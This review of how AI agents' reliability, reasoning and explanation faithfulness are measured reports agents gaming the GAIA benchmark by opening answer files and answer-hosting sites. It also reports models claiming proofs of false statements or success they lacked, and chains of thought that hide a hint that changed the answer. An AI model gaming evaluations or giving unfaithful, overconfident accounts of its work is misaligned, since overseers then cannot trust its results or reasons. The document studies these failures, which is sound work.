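Outcome consistency remained a weakness. A task with mixed results scores either 0.36 or 0.04, so the agent with the best score, 0.87, had mixed results on roughly 14–20% of tasks, giving both benchmarks equal weight. The agent with the lowest score, 0.55, had mixed results on about 47–70%. The least accurate agent did well on this metric mainly because it failed so many tasks every time.

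Agents were better at choosing the same types of action than at performing them in the same order. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they can solve a task in more ways. Costs were hard to predict, especially on GAIA.

Tool faults hardly affected most agents. Twelve of the 15 scored at least 0.95 on tool faults, but only two did so on paraphrases. The effect of paraphrasing depended strongly on the benchmark. Most leading models handled paraphrases well on τ-bench, but several lost many points on GAIA. In τ-bench, an airline customer who phrases a request oddly still needs one of a few standard procedures. In GAIA, where agents search the open web, a slight misreading can send an agent to the wrong sites, and its later steps build on that mistake.

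Newer models, especially Anthropic's Claude models, were better calibrated than older ones, but most agents were still badly overconfident on τ-bench. Discrimination, which measures whether an agent is less confident when it is wrong, generally improved on τ-bench but stagnated or declined on GAIA. The most accurate agent had an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than chance, so a company could not use its confidence figures to decide which results an employee should check.

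Recent models broke fewer rules, and wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. The safety comparison depends mostly on τ-bench, since nearly all the agents in Princeton University's *Safety on GAIA*, which covers an earlier round of tests, scored 0.99 or 1.00. Ten of the 15 agents had a harm score of 0.50 or less, so their violations had an average weight of at least 0.5, the weight for errors classed as high severity in the judge's instructions. The paper's description of most violations as low to moderate in severity therefore sounds too reassuring.

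### How well the tests support the findings

The contrast between tool faults and paraphrases is weaker than it looks, because the fault test was mild. According to the published code outline, the program that injected a fault also retried the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. All three retries fail about 10% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). Faults were injected into 20% of calls, so the agent encountered one in only about 2% of its calls. An agent that makes 20 calls would have about a one-in-three chance of encountering a fault. High scores on this test are therefore weak evidence of how agents would handle a service that stays down.

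The researchers removed formatting errors and any paraphrase shorter than ten characters, but these filters would not catch a change in meaning or difficulty. In one of their examples, the original task is to find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. The paraphrase names Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the city. Paraphrases like this make a task easier and could hide losses elsewhere.

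Two benchmarks are also a narrow basis for claims about agents in general, and 26 airline tasks are very few. An accuracy of 80% on them has a standard error of up to eight points as an estimate of performance on similar tasks. Neighbouring agents in the overall ranking often differ by only 0.01, and such differences mean little.

Each benchmark used a single scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and passes the results back to it. The reviewer on PREreview notes that developers improve reliability mainly through the scaffold, for example by adding retries or requiring a person to approve the next step. The same model could therefore have a different reliability profile in a commercial product.

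Scaffolds can also let agents cheat. When Princeton University researchers checked their scaffold for GAIA, they found that an agent could open a file containing the correct answer and recognise the benchmark from folder names. Many agents went straight to websites that host the answers. The researchers report that the final version prevents this by removing the answers, hiding the benchmark's name and blocking common sites that host the answers.

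Safety scores rely on GPT-4o to judge both whether an agent broke a rule and how much harm it could have done. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that this judge may be unreliable, and plan to test measures that people have validated. Until then, large differences in compliance, such as 0.67 against 0.99, are more trustworthy than small differences in the harm score, which for the safest agents is based on very few violations.

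The choice of metrics was also partly subjective. The researchers chose them before running the experiments, so they did not pick metrics to fit the results. But the PREreview reviewer notes that the equal weights have no particular justification, and the overall score may include the same property twice because some metrics are closely related. The separate scores are more useful to a company than the overall one. Moderate consistency may be enough if an employee approves everything an agent does, but an agent that issues refunds unattended needs high consistency and compliance.

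### Recoverability and governability

The profile describes how an agent fails but not what happens after the failure. The review *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, September 2026) keeps the four dimensions and adds two for systems that act on the outside world or store information between tasks.

Recoverability is the degree to which people or software can detect a failure, stop it, contain it and undo it. Evaluators can measure the average time to detect a failure, the average time to repair the damage, and what share of attempts to restore the previous state succeed. Governability is the degree to which people can check and restrict a system's decisions over time. It includes whether they can trace where the system's information came from, and whether the system deletes data when it has to.

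Suppose two companies use the same agent, and it wrongly deletes a customer table at each. One notices within a minute and restores a backup, while the other notices after three days and has no backup. The agent behaved the same way in both cases, so a profile of the agent alone would not show that the second company suffered a far greater loss.

Rabanser and colleagues exclude repair time and similar properties because these depend on the infrastructure around an agent rather than on its behaviour. Pan and colleagues evaluate the whole system, including its permissions, memory and human supervisors. The narrower approach suits a company choosing between models, but a company deciding whether to let an agent run unattended needs the broader one, because good backups may make an imperfect agent acceptable and excessive permissions may make a good one dangerous.

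The broader approach also gives credit for stopping errors before they take effect. Pan and colleagues recommend checking every tool call against the agent's permissions, using a separate program that the agent can't switch off. An evaluator can then report how many unsafe actions the program blocked, how many it missed and how often it blocked harmless ones. They also count handing a case to a person as reliable behaviour when the system recognises that it lacks support for a conclusion. τ-bench would usually mark such a run as a failure, because the database never reaches the required state.

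Pan and colleagues measure severity much as Rabanser and colleagues do, by multiplying the probability of a violation by its average severity, but they warn that averages are a poor guide when most failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic. A test with 26 tasks could easily include no catastrophic failures. Pan and colleagues therefore recommend deliberately testing agents under dangerous conditions, such as corrupted memory or misleading web pages, and then monitoring them in actual use.

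Monitoring produces failure rates only if someone also records how much the system was used. Ten unauthorised purchases in a thousand tasks is a much higher failure rate than ten in ten million tasks. Pan and colleagues examined reports from self-driving car tests in California, where companies recorded both the miles driven and each time a car left autonomous mode. Four companies ranked in a different order by the number of these events than by events per mile. For agents, the equivalent of mileage could be hours of work or the number of tool calls, but developers rarely record it. The review's case studies cover self-driving cars, a classifier and errors in machine perception, so they offer no recoverability or governability scores for language model agents.

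## The argument for grading the reasoning as well as the answer

An employee who has to approve an agent's decisions needs sound reasons as well as a result. Scores based on accuracy, repeated attempts or penalties for wrong answers don't detect faulty reasoning behind a right answer, so some researchers also grade the steps of a solution.

The reasoning steps matter when the task is to produce an argument, as in a mathematical proof, or when another person has to check a decision before acting on it, as with a diagnosis or a refused loan. They hardly matter for many other tasks, such as finding how many grams are in a pound, where the user just needs the number.

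### An error that cancels out

Circle A has a radius of 6 cm and circle B has a radius of 3 cm. Asked how many times B's area would fit into A's, a model writes:

- Step 0: The diameters are 12 cm and 6 cm.
- Step 1: The area of a circle is π times the diameter squared, so the areas are 144π and 36π square centimetres.
- Step 2: 144π ÷ 36π = 4, so the answer is 4.

The answer is right, but step 1 is wrong. A circle's area is π times the radius squared, so both of the model's areas are four times too large, and the division in step 2 cancels the mistake. Anyone who used 144π to work out how much paint circle A needs would buy four times too much.

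### Finding the first wrong step

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) turned this kind of marking into a test. A model receives a problem and a solution split into numbered steps, and must return the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if every step is correct. For the circles, the right response is 1. ProcessBench therefore measures how well a model marks solutions, not how well it solves problems.

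The test requires finding only the first error because later steps are hard to judge. Step 2 above correctly divides two wrong numbers, and experts could reasonably disagree about whether to call it right.

Twelve open-weight models wrote the 3,400 solutions. Annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics checked them for wrong calculations, invalid deductions, misused concepts and missing justifications. Three annotators marked each solution, and up to two more joined if they disagreed. The researchers kept a solution only if three annotators agreed, and discarded about 30%.

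If a is the share of flawed solutions in which a model finds the first wrong step, and b is the share of correct solutions that it accepts, its score is:

F1 = 2ab/(a + b)

A model that approves every solution finds none of the errors and scores 0. One that finds 60% of the errors and accepts 90% of the correct solutions scores 72%. In 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9% and GPT-4o scored 61.9%. Researchers still use the test to develop models that grade reasoning. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports very low scores for a grading model whose training relied on step labels that were guessed automatically.

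The annotations also show how often a right answer came with a wrong step:

| Source of the problems | Right answers with at least one wrong step |
|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 3.5% |
| MATH (competition maths) | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad problems) | 51.8% |

On easy problems, a right answer was good evidence of right reasoning, but on the hardest ones, only about half of the right answers came from right reasoning. The exact percentages come from a mixture of 2024 models, and the discarded solutions may have been harder than the rest. Zheng and colleagues also warn that a developer who rewards only right answers during training will reward many flawed solutions.

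### Olympiad proofs in 2025

A proof usually has no short answer to check against a key, so someone has to read it to grade it. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave eleven reasoning models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). They began testing within hours of the problems' release, so the first models could not have trained on them.

Each model attempted each problem four times. Two experts independently marked every solution out of seven points, giving partial credit for real progress. A May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 had the highest average score, 12.6 points out of 42, or 30%. Seven of the eleven models scored below 5%, and only one of their 168 attempts was a perfect solution.

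The graders noted the first failure in each solution. Flawed logic was the most common, and models often called an essential step trivial instead of proving it. They also assumed that a pattern in a few small cases would always hold. Their algebra and arithmetic were mostly sound. The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem, whereas human contestants usually know when they have failed.

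Around the same time, leading models matched top human contestants on the AIME, where only the final number counts. The lower USAMO scores therefore seemed to make a very strong case for grading proofs, but USAMO problems are also harder, so the gap could reflect difficulty as well as poor reasoning.

### Marking the same solutions both ways

A fairer comparison grades the same solutions by their answers and by their steps. Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, using IneqMath, a set of 200 new olympiad-level problems. Each has a short answer, either the best constant in an inequality or the relation between two expressions.

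One simple problem of this type asks for the largest C such that a + b ≥ C√(ab) for all positive a and b. A model can guess the answer, 2, by trying a = b = 1. To show that 2 works for all positive a and b, the model needs an argument. For example, (√a − √b)² ≥ 0 rearranges to a + b ≥ 2√(ab).

Five LLM judges marked each solution. One checked the answer, and the other four looked for conclusions drawn from a few examples, missing or unsupported steps, rounding where the problem needs exact values, and arithmetic mistakes. A solution counted as fully correct only if it passed all five.

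| Model | Right answer | Right answer and no flagged step |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 71.5% | 6.0% |
| o4-mini | 65.0% | 15.5% |
| o1 | 62.5% | 8.0% |
| o3 | 37.0% | 21.0% |
| Average | 43.0% | 5.0% |

The ranking changed along with the scores. Grok 3 mini had the most right answers, while o3 had the most fully correct solutions. The main test capped the length of the reasoning models' replies, which lowered some of their scores. With a higher cap, o3 reached about 31% on the stricter measure.

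On average, the judges flagged missing or unsupported steps in 85.0% of solutions and arithmetic mistakes in only 6.8%. A step can lack support and still be true, so the collapse in scores does not mean that nearly all of the reasoning was false. The judge for missing steps agreed with human markers on 96% of a sample. The arithmetic judge agreed on only 71%, but it flagged too few solutions to explain the collapse.

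Human graders with more lenient rules found a smaller gap between accuracy on final answers and accuracy on proofs. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 experts graded 5,062 proofs under guidelines that specified which omissions were acceptable. On problems with a final answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8% of its accuracy when it also had to give a correct proof, while o3 lost almost 30%. The size of the gap therefore depends on the model and on how complete a proof the grader expects.

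### Right diagnoses with flawed explanations

In *Hidden Flaws Behind Expert-Level Accuracy of Multimodal GPT-4 Vision in Medicine*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) examined the same problem in medicine. They gave GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images, 207 multiple-choice questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge. The model had to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge, and then reason step by step to an answer. Nine physicians answered the questions in their own specialties and graded each part of the model's explanations.

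GPT-4V chose the right answer 81.6% of the time, compared with 77.8% for physicians who could not look anything up. The difference was not statistically significant. Physicians who could use outside sources chose the right answer 95.2% of the time.

GPT-4V's explanation was flawed in 35.5% of the cases it got right. By these figures, it gave a right answer with a sound explanation on about 53% of all questions. Most of the flaws concerned the image, which it misdescribed in 27.2% of the cases it got right. For example, it correctly identified one patient's malignant syphilis but did not recognise that two skin lesions photographed from different angles had the same cause.

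Only one physician marked each explanation in the main analysis. When others re-marked a sample of 34 cases, agreement on the image descriptions was only moderate, at 0.470 out of a possible 1. Nobody marked the physicians' own explanations, so we don't know how often they too were right for partly wrong reasons. GPT-4V is long out of date, and its error rates are a poor guide to current models. The study is still a clear example of a model that matched physicians on accuracy while often misreading the evidence.

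### Whether the gap has narrowed

On contest mathematics, the gap has almost disappeared for the best models. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes MathArena, a platform where researchers regularly test new models on mathematics. For the 2026 USAMO, a panel of language models graded the proofs, and people then reviewed every solution. In another MathArena test, BrokenArXiv, researchers alter claims from recent papers to make them false, then ask models to prove them. A model passes if it points out that the claim is false or says that it can't prove it.

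| Model | Final-answer contests | USAMO 2026 proofs | BrokenArXiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 98.2% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3% | 95.2% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85.8% | 74.4% | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 76.1% | 60.7% | 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | 47.0% | 4.5% |

GPT-5.5 scored 98.2%, while the best model that Petrov and colleagues tested on the previous year's problems scored 30%. Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-v4-Pro still did much worse on proofs than on final answers. Six problems are too few to rank models reliably, and the columns cover different problems, but the improvement is far too large to be due to chance.

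Results from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) show the same trend. The models in *MathArena* (2025) scored below 40% on the 2025 proofs. In July 2026, Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores, which only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved (The Straits Times, *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest*, 2026). An investor reported perfect scores for four other models, but AI agents marked those, whereas the IMO's organisers marked the two companies' solutions (Jurnalul, *Premieră mondială*, 2026).

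Earlier research suggested that the gap might grow with model size, because a large model may produce the right answer without working it out. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports the opposite for newer models, among which the best and largest have the smallest gaps.

Models still write incomplete proofs when the mathematics is harder and less familiar. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), experts marked university-level proofs, and models scored almost perfectly where a standard method applied. In combinatorics, however, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote an acceptable proof for only 27.3% of the problems. In analysis, models often averaged about 0.88 out of 1 with partial credit, but a smaller share of their proofs were complete. Howlett (2026) reports in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* that the best model got six or seven of ten research-level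 problems right.

BrokenArXiv shows that models sometimes claim to prove false statements, a weakness that an olympiad can't expose because contestants can trust that a statement they are told to prove is true. Even GPT-5.5 claimed to prove 28% of the false statements. A mathematician with a new conjecture doesn't know whether it is true, and could spend days checking a convincing false proof.

### Formal proof checking

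The strictest way to grade a proof is to have a computer check it. Lean is a programming language in which people or models write a mathematical statement and its proof. A program then checks that every step follows from the axioms and from results already proved, and rejects the proof if any step fails, so no grader has to decide whether a gap is acceptable.

Lean can check only what someone has expressed in its language, and much of research mathematics relies on concepts that nobody has yet formalised. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) therefore predicts that graders will keep marking most proofs in ordinary language until Lean covers enough of these concepts. Formal checking is much less useful outside mathematics and software, because conclusions such as a diagnosis of syphilis cannot be derived from axioms.

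The formal statement must also mean the same as the original. A translator might turn a theorem about numbers greater than 3 into one about numbers that are both greater than 3 and less than 3. No such numbers exist, so Lean would accept a proof of any claim about them. The proof would be valid but would show nothing about the original theorem.

MathArena's Lean test, which has 41 problems from recent papers, guards against this. A language model translates each statement into Lean, a human expert checks the translation, and a separate tool makes sure the model under test has not changed the statement's meaning. GPT-5.5 proved seven of the 41 (17.1%), though it correctly answered 74.1% of MathArena's research questions that have a short final answer.

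The two sets contain different problems, and a single Lean proof may need thousands of lines. A low score in Lean may therefore mean that a model can't formalise an argument, even if it could write a good proof in English. In 2025, Dekoninck and colleagues found a similar difference on problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved four times as many problems in ordinary language as the best specialised model did in Lean.

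### Does the route matter if the answer is right?

Users often need only the answer. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it worked, and a company may reasonably treat a model's forecasts the same way if they keep coming true. Marking only the answer is also quicker and less open to dispute. A program can check whether two numbers match, but when two experts marked the same proof in the Open Proof Corpus, they disagreed about one time in ten.

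Step marking can also penalise good work. A grader working from a standard solution may reject an unusual but valid route. Both the ProcessBench annotators and the physicians in the GPT-4V study saw reference answers, which might have drawn them towards the expected reasoning. Graders can be too strict about small omissions as well. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) compared several sets of instructions for models that grade proofs and found that one made them much more likely to reject correct proofs. GPT-5.2's performance as a grader fell by 27.3%. Formal checking is stricter still. Petrov and colleagues point out that a minor slip can cause an otherwise valid proof to fail.

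Graders can mostly avoid penalizing valid but unusual solutions by checking whether each step follows, rather than whether it matches the standard solution. Petrov and colleagues awarded points for sound approaches that their marking scheme did not cover. In ProcessBench, a grading model's F1 score also falls when it rejects correct solutions.

The case for judging only outcomes is strongest when someone can check them. A developer can run a program against good tests, and a forecaster can wait for the result. A benchmark always has an answer key, but a mathematician with a new theorem has none and has to rely on the argument. A doctor who has to start treatment before any test confirms the diagnosis must do the same.

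A model may write a sound argument that is not what produced its answer. This matters for a diagnosis or a loan decision, because the person who approves the decision may be relying on reasons that played no part in it. It doesn't matter for a proof, since the proof's validity doesn't depend on how the model found it.

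## How to test whether an explanation is true to the decision

An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually produced the answer. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan because of the applicant's postcode, but its written explanation is that the applicant's debts are too high. That explanation is unfaithful even if the debts are high, and an employee who checks them will miss the reason for the refusal. Many researchers assume that a chain of thought is faithful. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 papers from the previous year that used chains of thought also treated them as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on medical AI, the share was 16 out of 42.

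### Plausible and faithful explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation shows how the model reached its prediction, from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. In the paper's example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge wrongly believes it shows how the model reached its prediction.

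Readers' approval of an explanation measures only how plausible it is, because readers can't see what happened inside the model. Comparing the explanation with one written by an expert has a similar flaw, because the expert describes what the model should have considered. When a model answers wrongly for a bad reason, a faithful explanation gives that reason, which no expert would have written.

Accuracy doesn't measure faithfulness either, since a model can give the same right answers with true or false explanations. The accuracy of the people who use the explanations also doesn't measure it. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words, and they would make better decisions. But the highlights would show nothing about why the system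 chose its answer.

### Hint tests

One way around this problem is to add a cause to the question and check whether the explanation mentions it. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, describe the steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue that points to a different option, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B.
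3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the option in the cue.
4. Have an LLM judge decide whether the chain of thought admits that the cue influenced the answer.

The score is the share of switched answers for which the model's explanation mentions the influence. In one example, a model correctly names the Mississippian culture as the builders of temple mounds. When a professor favours the Hohokam culture, the model switches to that answer. One of its responses explains that it should respect the professor's choice. Another claims that the Hohokam built the mounds and does not mention the professor.

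Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. According to Chua and Evans, older models such as GPT-3.5 did badly, arguing for the suggested answer without mentioning the cue. Models trained to reason at length do better. With the professor cue, DeepSeek-R1's explanations described the cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, a similar model without that training. The result depends heavily on the cue. R1's rate fell to 25% when a black square marked the suggested option, and no model scored much above zero when it changed its answer after a user asked "Are you sure?"

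In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested models with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged 25% of the hints that changed its answers, and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39%.

Young ran similar hints on 12 open-weight models and 498 questions, and found 10,276 answers that had switched to the hinted option. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with a range from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's size explained only about 7% of the variation. The kind of hint mattered more:

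| What the hint claims | Share of switched answers with the hint acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

Chua and Evans suggest that training may be partly responsible for low scores. Developers often train models with a reward model, which scores whole responses by how much people would probably like them. Chua and Evans used GPT-4o as the reward model and gave it pairs of responses to the same question. It strongly preferred the responses that left out the cue. This evidence is indirect because they didn't test the companies' own reward models, but it illustrates how rewarding plausibility could make explanations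 less faithful.

### Answers that change by chance

A model sometimes changes its answer for reasons unrelated to the hint. Chua and Evans found that this happened about 1–5% of the time, while their hints made the reasoning models switch about 10–30% of the time. If the hint didn't cause the change, an explanation that leaves it out isn't unfaithful, and counting it as unfaithful makes the faithfulness score too low.

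The Anthropic researchers corrected for this by assuming that a chance switch is equally likely to land on any of the other options. Suppose an evaluator asks 1,000 questions with four options each and gets these results after adding the hint:

| Result | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| Model keeps its answer | 740 |
| Model switches to the hinted option | 200 |
| Model switches to one of the other two options | 60 |

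The chain of thought acknowledges the hint in 51 of the 200 switches to the hinted option, an uncorrected score of 25.5%. There were also 60 switches to the other two options, or 30 per option, which the hint can't explain. About 30 of the 200 switches to the hinted option were therefore probably chance as well, which leaves about 170 that the hint caused. The corrected score is 51/170, or 30%.

The assumption fails when the hint points to the right answer, because a model that got a question wrong and tries again is more likely to choose the right answer than another wrong one. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this for *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) by giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet the same 198 science questions twice without a hint. The model got 52 questions wrong the first time and 16 of those right the second time. If 100 of the 200 switches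 in the invented example had been corrections of this kind, the true score would be 51/100, or 51%.

Evaluators can avoid most of the problem by choosing different questions. *CRoS* (2026) uses questions that the model answers correctly without help, adds hints that point to wrong answers, and leaves out the answer options, so that the model is unlikely to reach the hinted answer by chance. METR used hard maths problems with whole-number answers, and kept only those that a model had failed in all ten attempts.

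### The same reasoning can get different scores

The score also depends on the method used to identify acknowledgements. Young's companion study, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases. A search for telltale phrases gave a score of 74.4%. Adding a panel of three LLM judges for the unclear cases gave 82.6%. Having Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint gave 69.7%. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under the second method, with 98.9%, and seventh under the third, with 68.3%.

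DeepSeek-R1's scores of 39% and 74.8% in the two studies are hard to compare because Young's hints were more explicit, the judges used different criteria, and the model may have changed between the studies. Two models' scores can be compared only if the evaluator used the same hints and judge for both.

Which text the judge reads also matters. Young searched for words related to the hint in the models' reasoning and in the final answers that users see. They appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. An employee who sees only the final answer would therefore usually learn nothing about the hint. A word search can't distinguish an admission of influence from a passing mention of a professor, but the gap is far too large for that to explain all of it.

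Most hint tests leave out the cases in which a model keeps its original answer. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* reports that models kept a correct answer despite a misleading cue in 67–76% of cases, and that many of them didn't mention the cue in these cases either. This omission is less clearly a fault, since an explanation of what caused an answer shouldn't include a cue that had no effect. It still matters to someone who wants to know what the model detected in the prompt.

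### Deleting the evidence

Some explanations consist of the words in a text that supposedly led to the decision. An evaluator can test such an explanation by deleting those words, or by deleting everything else. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets, turned this into two scores. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives to its original answer when it reads text x. If r stands for the cited words and x∖r for the text without them:

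comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x∖r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

Suppose a model rates a film review as positive with a probability of 0.90 and cites the phrase "a joy from start to finish". Without the phrase, the probability falls to 0.35, so comprehensiveness is 0.55. With only the phrase, the probability is 0.85, so sufficiency is 0.05. Both results support the explanation, because a faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, a low sufficiency score.

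Many explanation methods give every word an importance score instead of picking out a phrase. For these, DeYoung and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and averaged the results. The table shows results for three methods on film reviews, with random scores for comparison. Attention uses weights from inside the model, gradients estimate how much a small change to each word would affect the output, and LIME fits a simple model to the original model's outputs for many altered versions of the text.

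| Method | Agreement with words people marked | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

On this dataset, attention agreed best with the words that people marked as evidence, but LIME did better on both tests of faithfulness. On e-SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, attention had a worse sufficiency score than random choice (0.583 against 0.487, where lower is better).

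Deletion makes these scores less reliable because it also makes the text unusual. The model's output for a review with half its words missing may change because the review is unlike anything in the training data, not because the missing words mattered. Developers can also raise the scores without improving the explanations. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) reports an extra procedure that raised the comprehensiveness of randomly chosen words on a set of medical texts from 0.05 to 0.65, while the model's performance on the task stayed the same. LIME scored 0.16 without the procedure.

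### Unfaithful or incomplete?

Deletion can also test a chain of thought. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes, or replaced it with dots, and checked whether the model's answer changed. If the answer doesn't change, the written reasoning probably had little effect on it. According to Young, they found that the effect varied widely between tasks.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, used deletion to challenge the hint tests. They ran hint tests on three small models, and at least 80% of the switched answers came with reasoning that didn't mention the hint. They then tested that reasoning in two other ways. Replacing it with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60%. The other test trains the model to forget one step of its reasoning and checks whether its answer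 changes. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the explanations that could be tested this way contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten.

Zaman and Srivastava conclude that many of these explanations are incomplete rather than unfaithful, because a few sentences can't describe all of the computation spread over a huge network. If a model omits the hint only because it can't include everything, they argue, it should mention the hint in some of its other attempts. They measured this with faithful@k, which uses the pass@k formula to estimate the chance that at least one of k explanations mentions the hint. With the professor hint, Gemma 3 4B reached nearly 0.9 at k = 16, while the two Llama models stayed below 0.5. More attempts made little difference when the hints were black squares or attached data.

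A model can have a high faithful@k even if most of its explanations omit the hint. If it mentioned the hint in only 13% of its explanations, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be about 89%, but a person who read only one explanation would have an 87% chance of seeing no mention of the hint.

Reasoning can affect the answer and still mislead the reader. In the temple mounds example, the professor's opinion may have led the model to write a false claim about the Hohokam, which may then have led to the wrong answer. If so, deleting the claim would change the answer, and the reasoning would pass the test. Zaman and Srivastava found evidence that hints partly work this way, through reasoning that never mentions them. But the bank employee needs to know about the postcode, and calling an explanation that omits it "incomplete" rather than "unfaithful" makes no difference to the applicant.

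### Predicting the model's other answers

A good explanation should also help people predict what the model will do next, which *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) calls counterfactual simulatability. In the test, a reader sees a question, the model's answer and its explanation, and then either predicts the model's answers to altered questions or says the explanation isn't enough to make a prediction. The two scores are precision, which is how often the predictions match the model's actual answers, and generality, which reflects how far the explanation helps with questions unlike the original.

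Suppose the bank's model rejects a loan application and generates the explanation that the repayments would exceed 40% of the applicant's income. A reader sees ten altered applications and can use the explanation to predict the model's decision on eight of them. If six of those predictions match the model's actual decisions, the explanation's precision is 75%.

Part of that 75% might come from common sense, because most people can guess that a bank will refuse someone with no income. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) therefore has people and LLM judges make predictions with and without the explanation. If readers were right 70% of the time without it and 75% with it, the explanation would add only five percentage points.

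This test comes closest to what users want from an explanation, but an explanation can pass it without giving the true cause. If people in one postcode mostly have low incomes, a model that decides by postcode will behave much like one that decides by income, so readers can predict its decisions well from an explanation that mentions only income. The error appears only if the altered applications include a rich applicant from the poor postcode. Zaman and Srivastava similarly point out that when a model is given a hint, a reader may be able to predict its answer from a chain of thought that never mentions the hint.

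### Looking inside the model

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for the causes of a model's decision in its internal calculations rather than in its words. Their methods also need testing, because a diagram of a network can be convincing but wrong, just as a written explanation can. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), compares such methods on four tasks and five models.

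The first half of the benchmark tests methods for finding circuits, the parts of a network and the connections between them that matter most for a task. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the evaluator measures how faithful circuits of different sizes are to the full model, and scores each method by the area under the resulting curve. A method does well if it finds small circuits that behave like the whole network. This is close to sufficiency, but it tests parts of the model instead of words.

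The second half tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular piece of information. The evaluator changes that information inside the model and checks whether the output changes as expected. When adding, for example, a model might keep track of whether to carry a 1. The sum 17 + 25 needs a carry, but 32 + 41 does not. If a method has found where the model stores the carry, copying it from the first sum into the second should change the second answer from 73 to 83. The rules of arithmetic determine the expected answer, so nobody has to judge whether the explanation sounds right.

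Mueller and colleagues found that the best method for finding stored information was one that researchers train with examples of what to look for. Sparse autoencoders, a popular method that needs no such examples, did no better than the model's raw neurons. In the later shared task, researchers improved on the benchmark's circuits by combining several methods and filtering out parts with unstable effects.

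A sparse autoencoder tries to break a model's internal state into recognisable concepts. It turns x, the list of numbers that represents the state, into a list z that is usually much longer and mostly zeros, and then rebuilds x from z:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The W and b terms are numbers learned in training, and σ is a simple function applied to each entry. Training makes the rebuilt version x̂ as close to x as possible while penalising nonzero entries of z. Researchers hope each entry of z will then stand for one concept, such as "this text is in French".

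*SAEBench* (2025) tests whether this works. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes one of its tests, in which a simple classifier uses only a few entries of z to identify a known fact, such as the language of a text or a person's profession. Other tests check whether researchers can use the entries to remove knowledge from the model or to stop it relying on a misleading correlation. These tests measure quality indirectly, because people know what language a text is in but have no list of the concepts that the model really uses.

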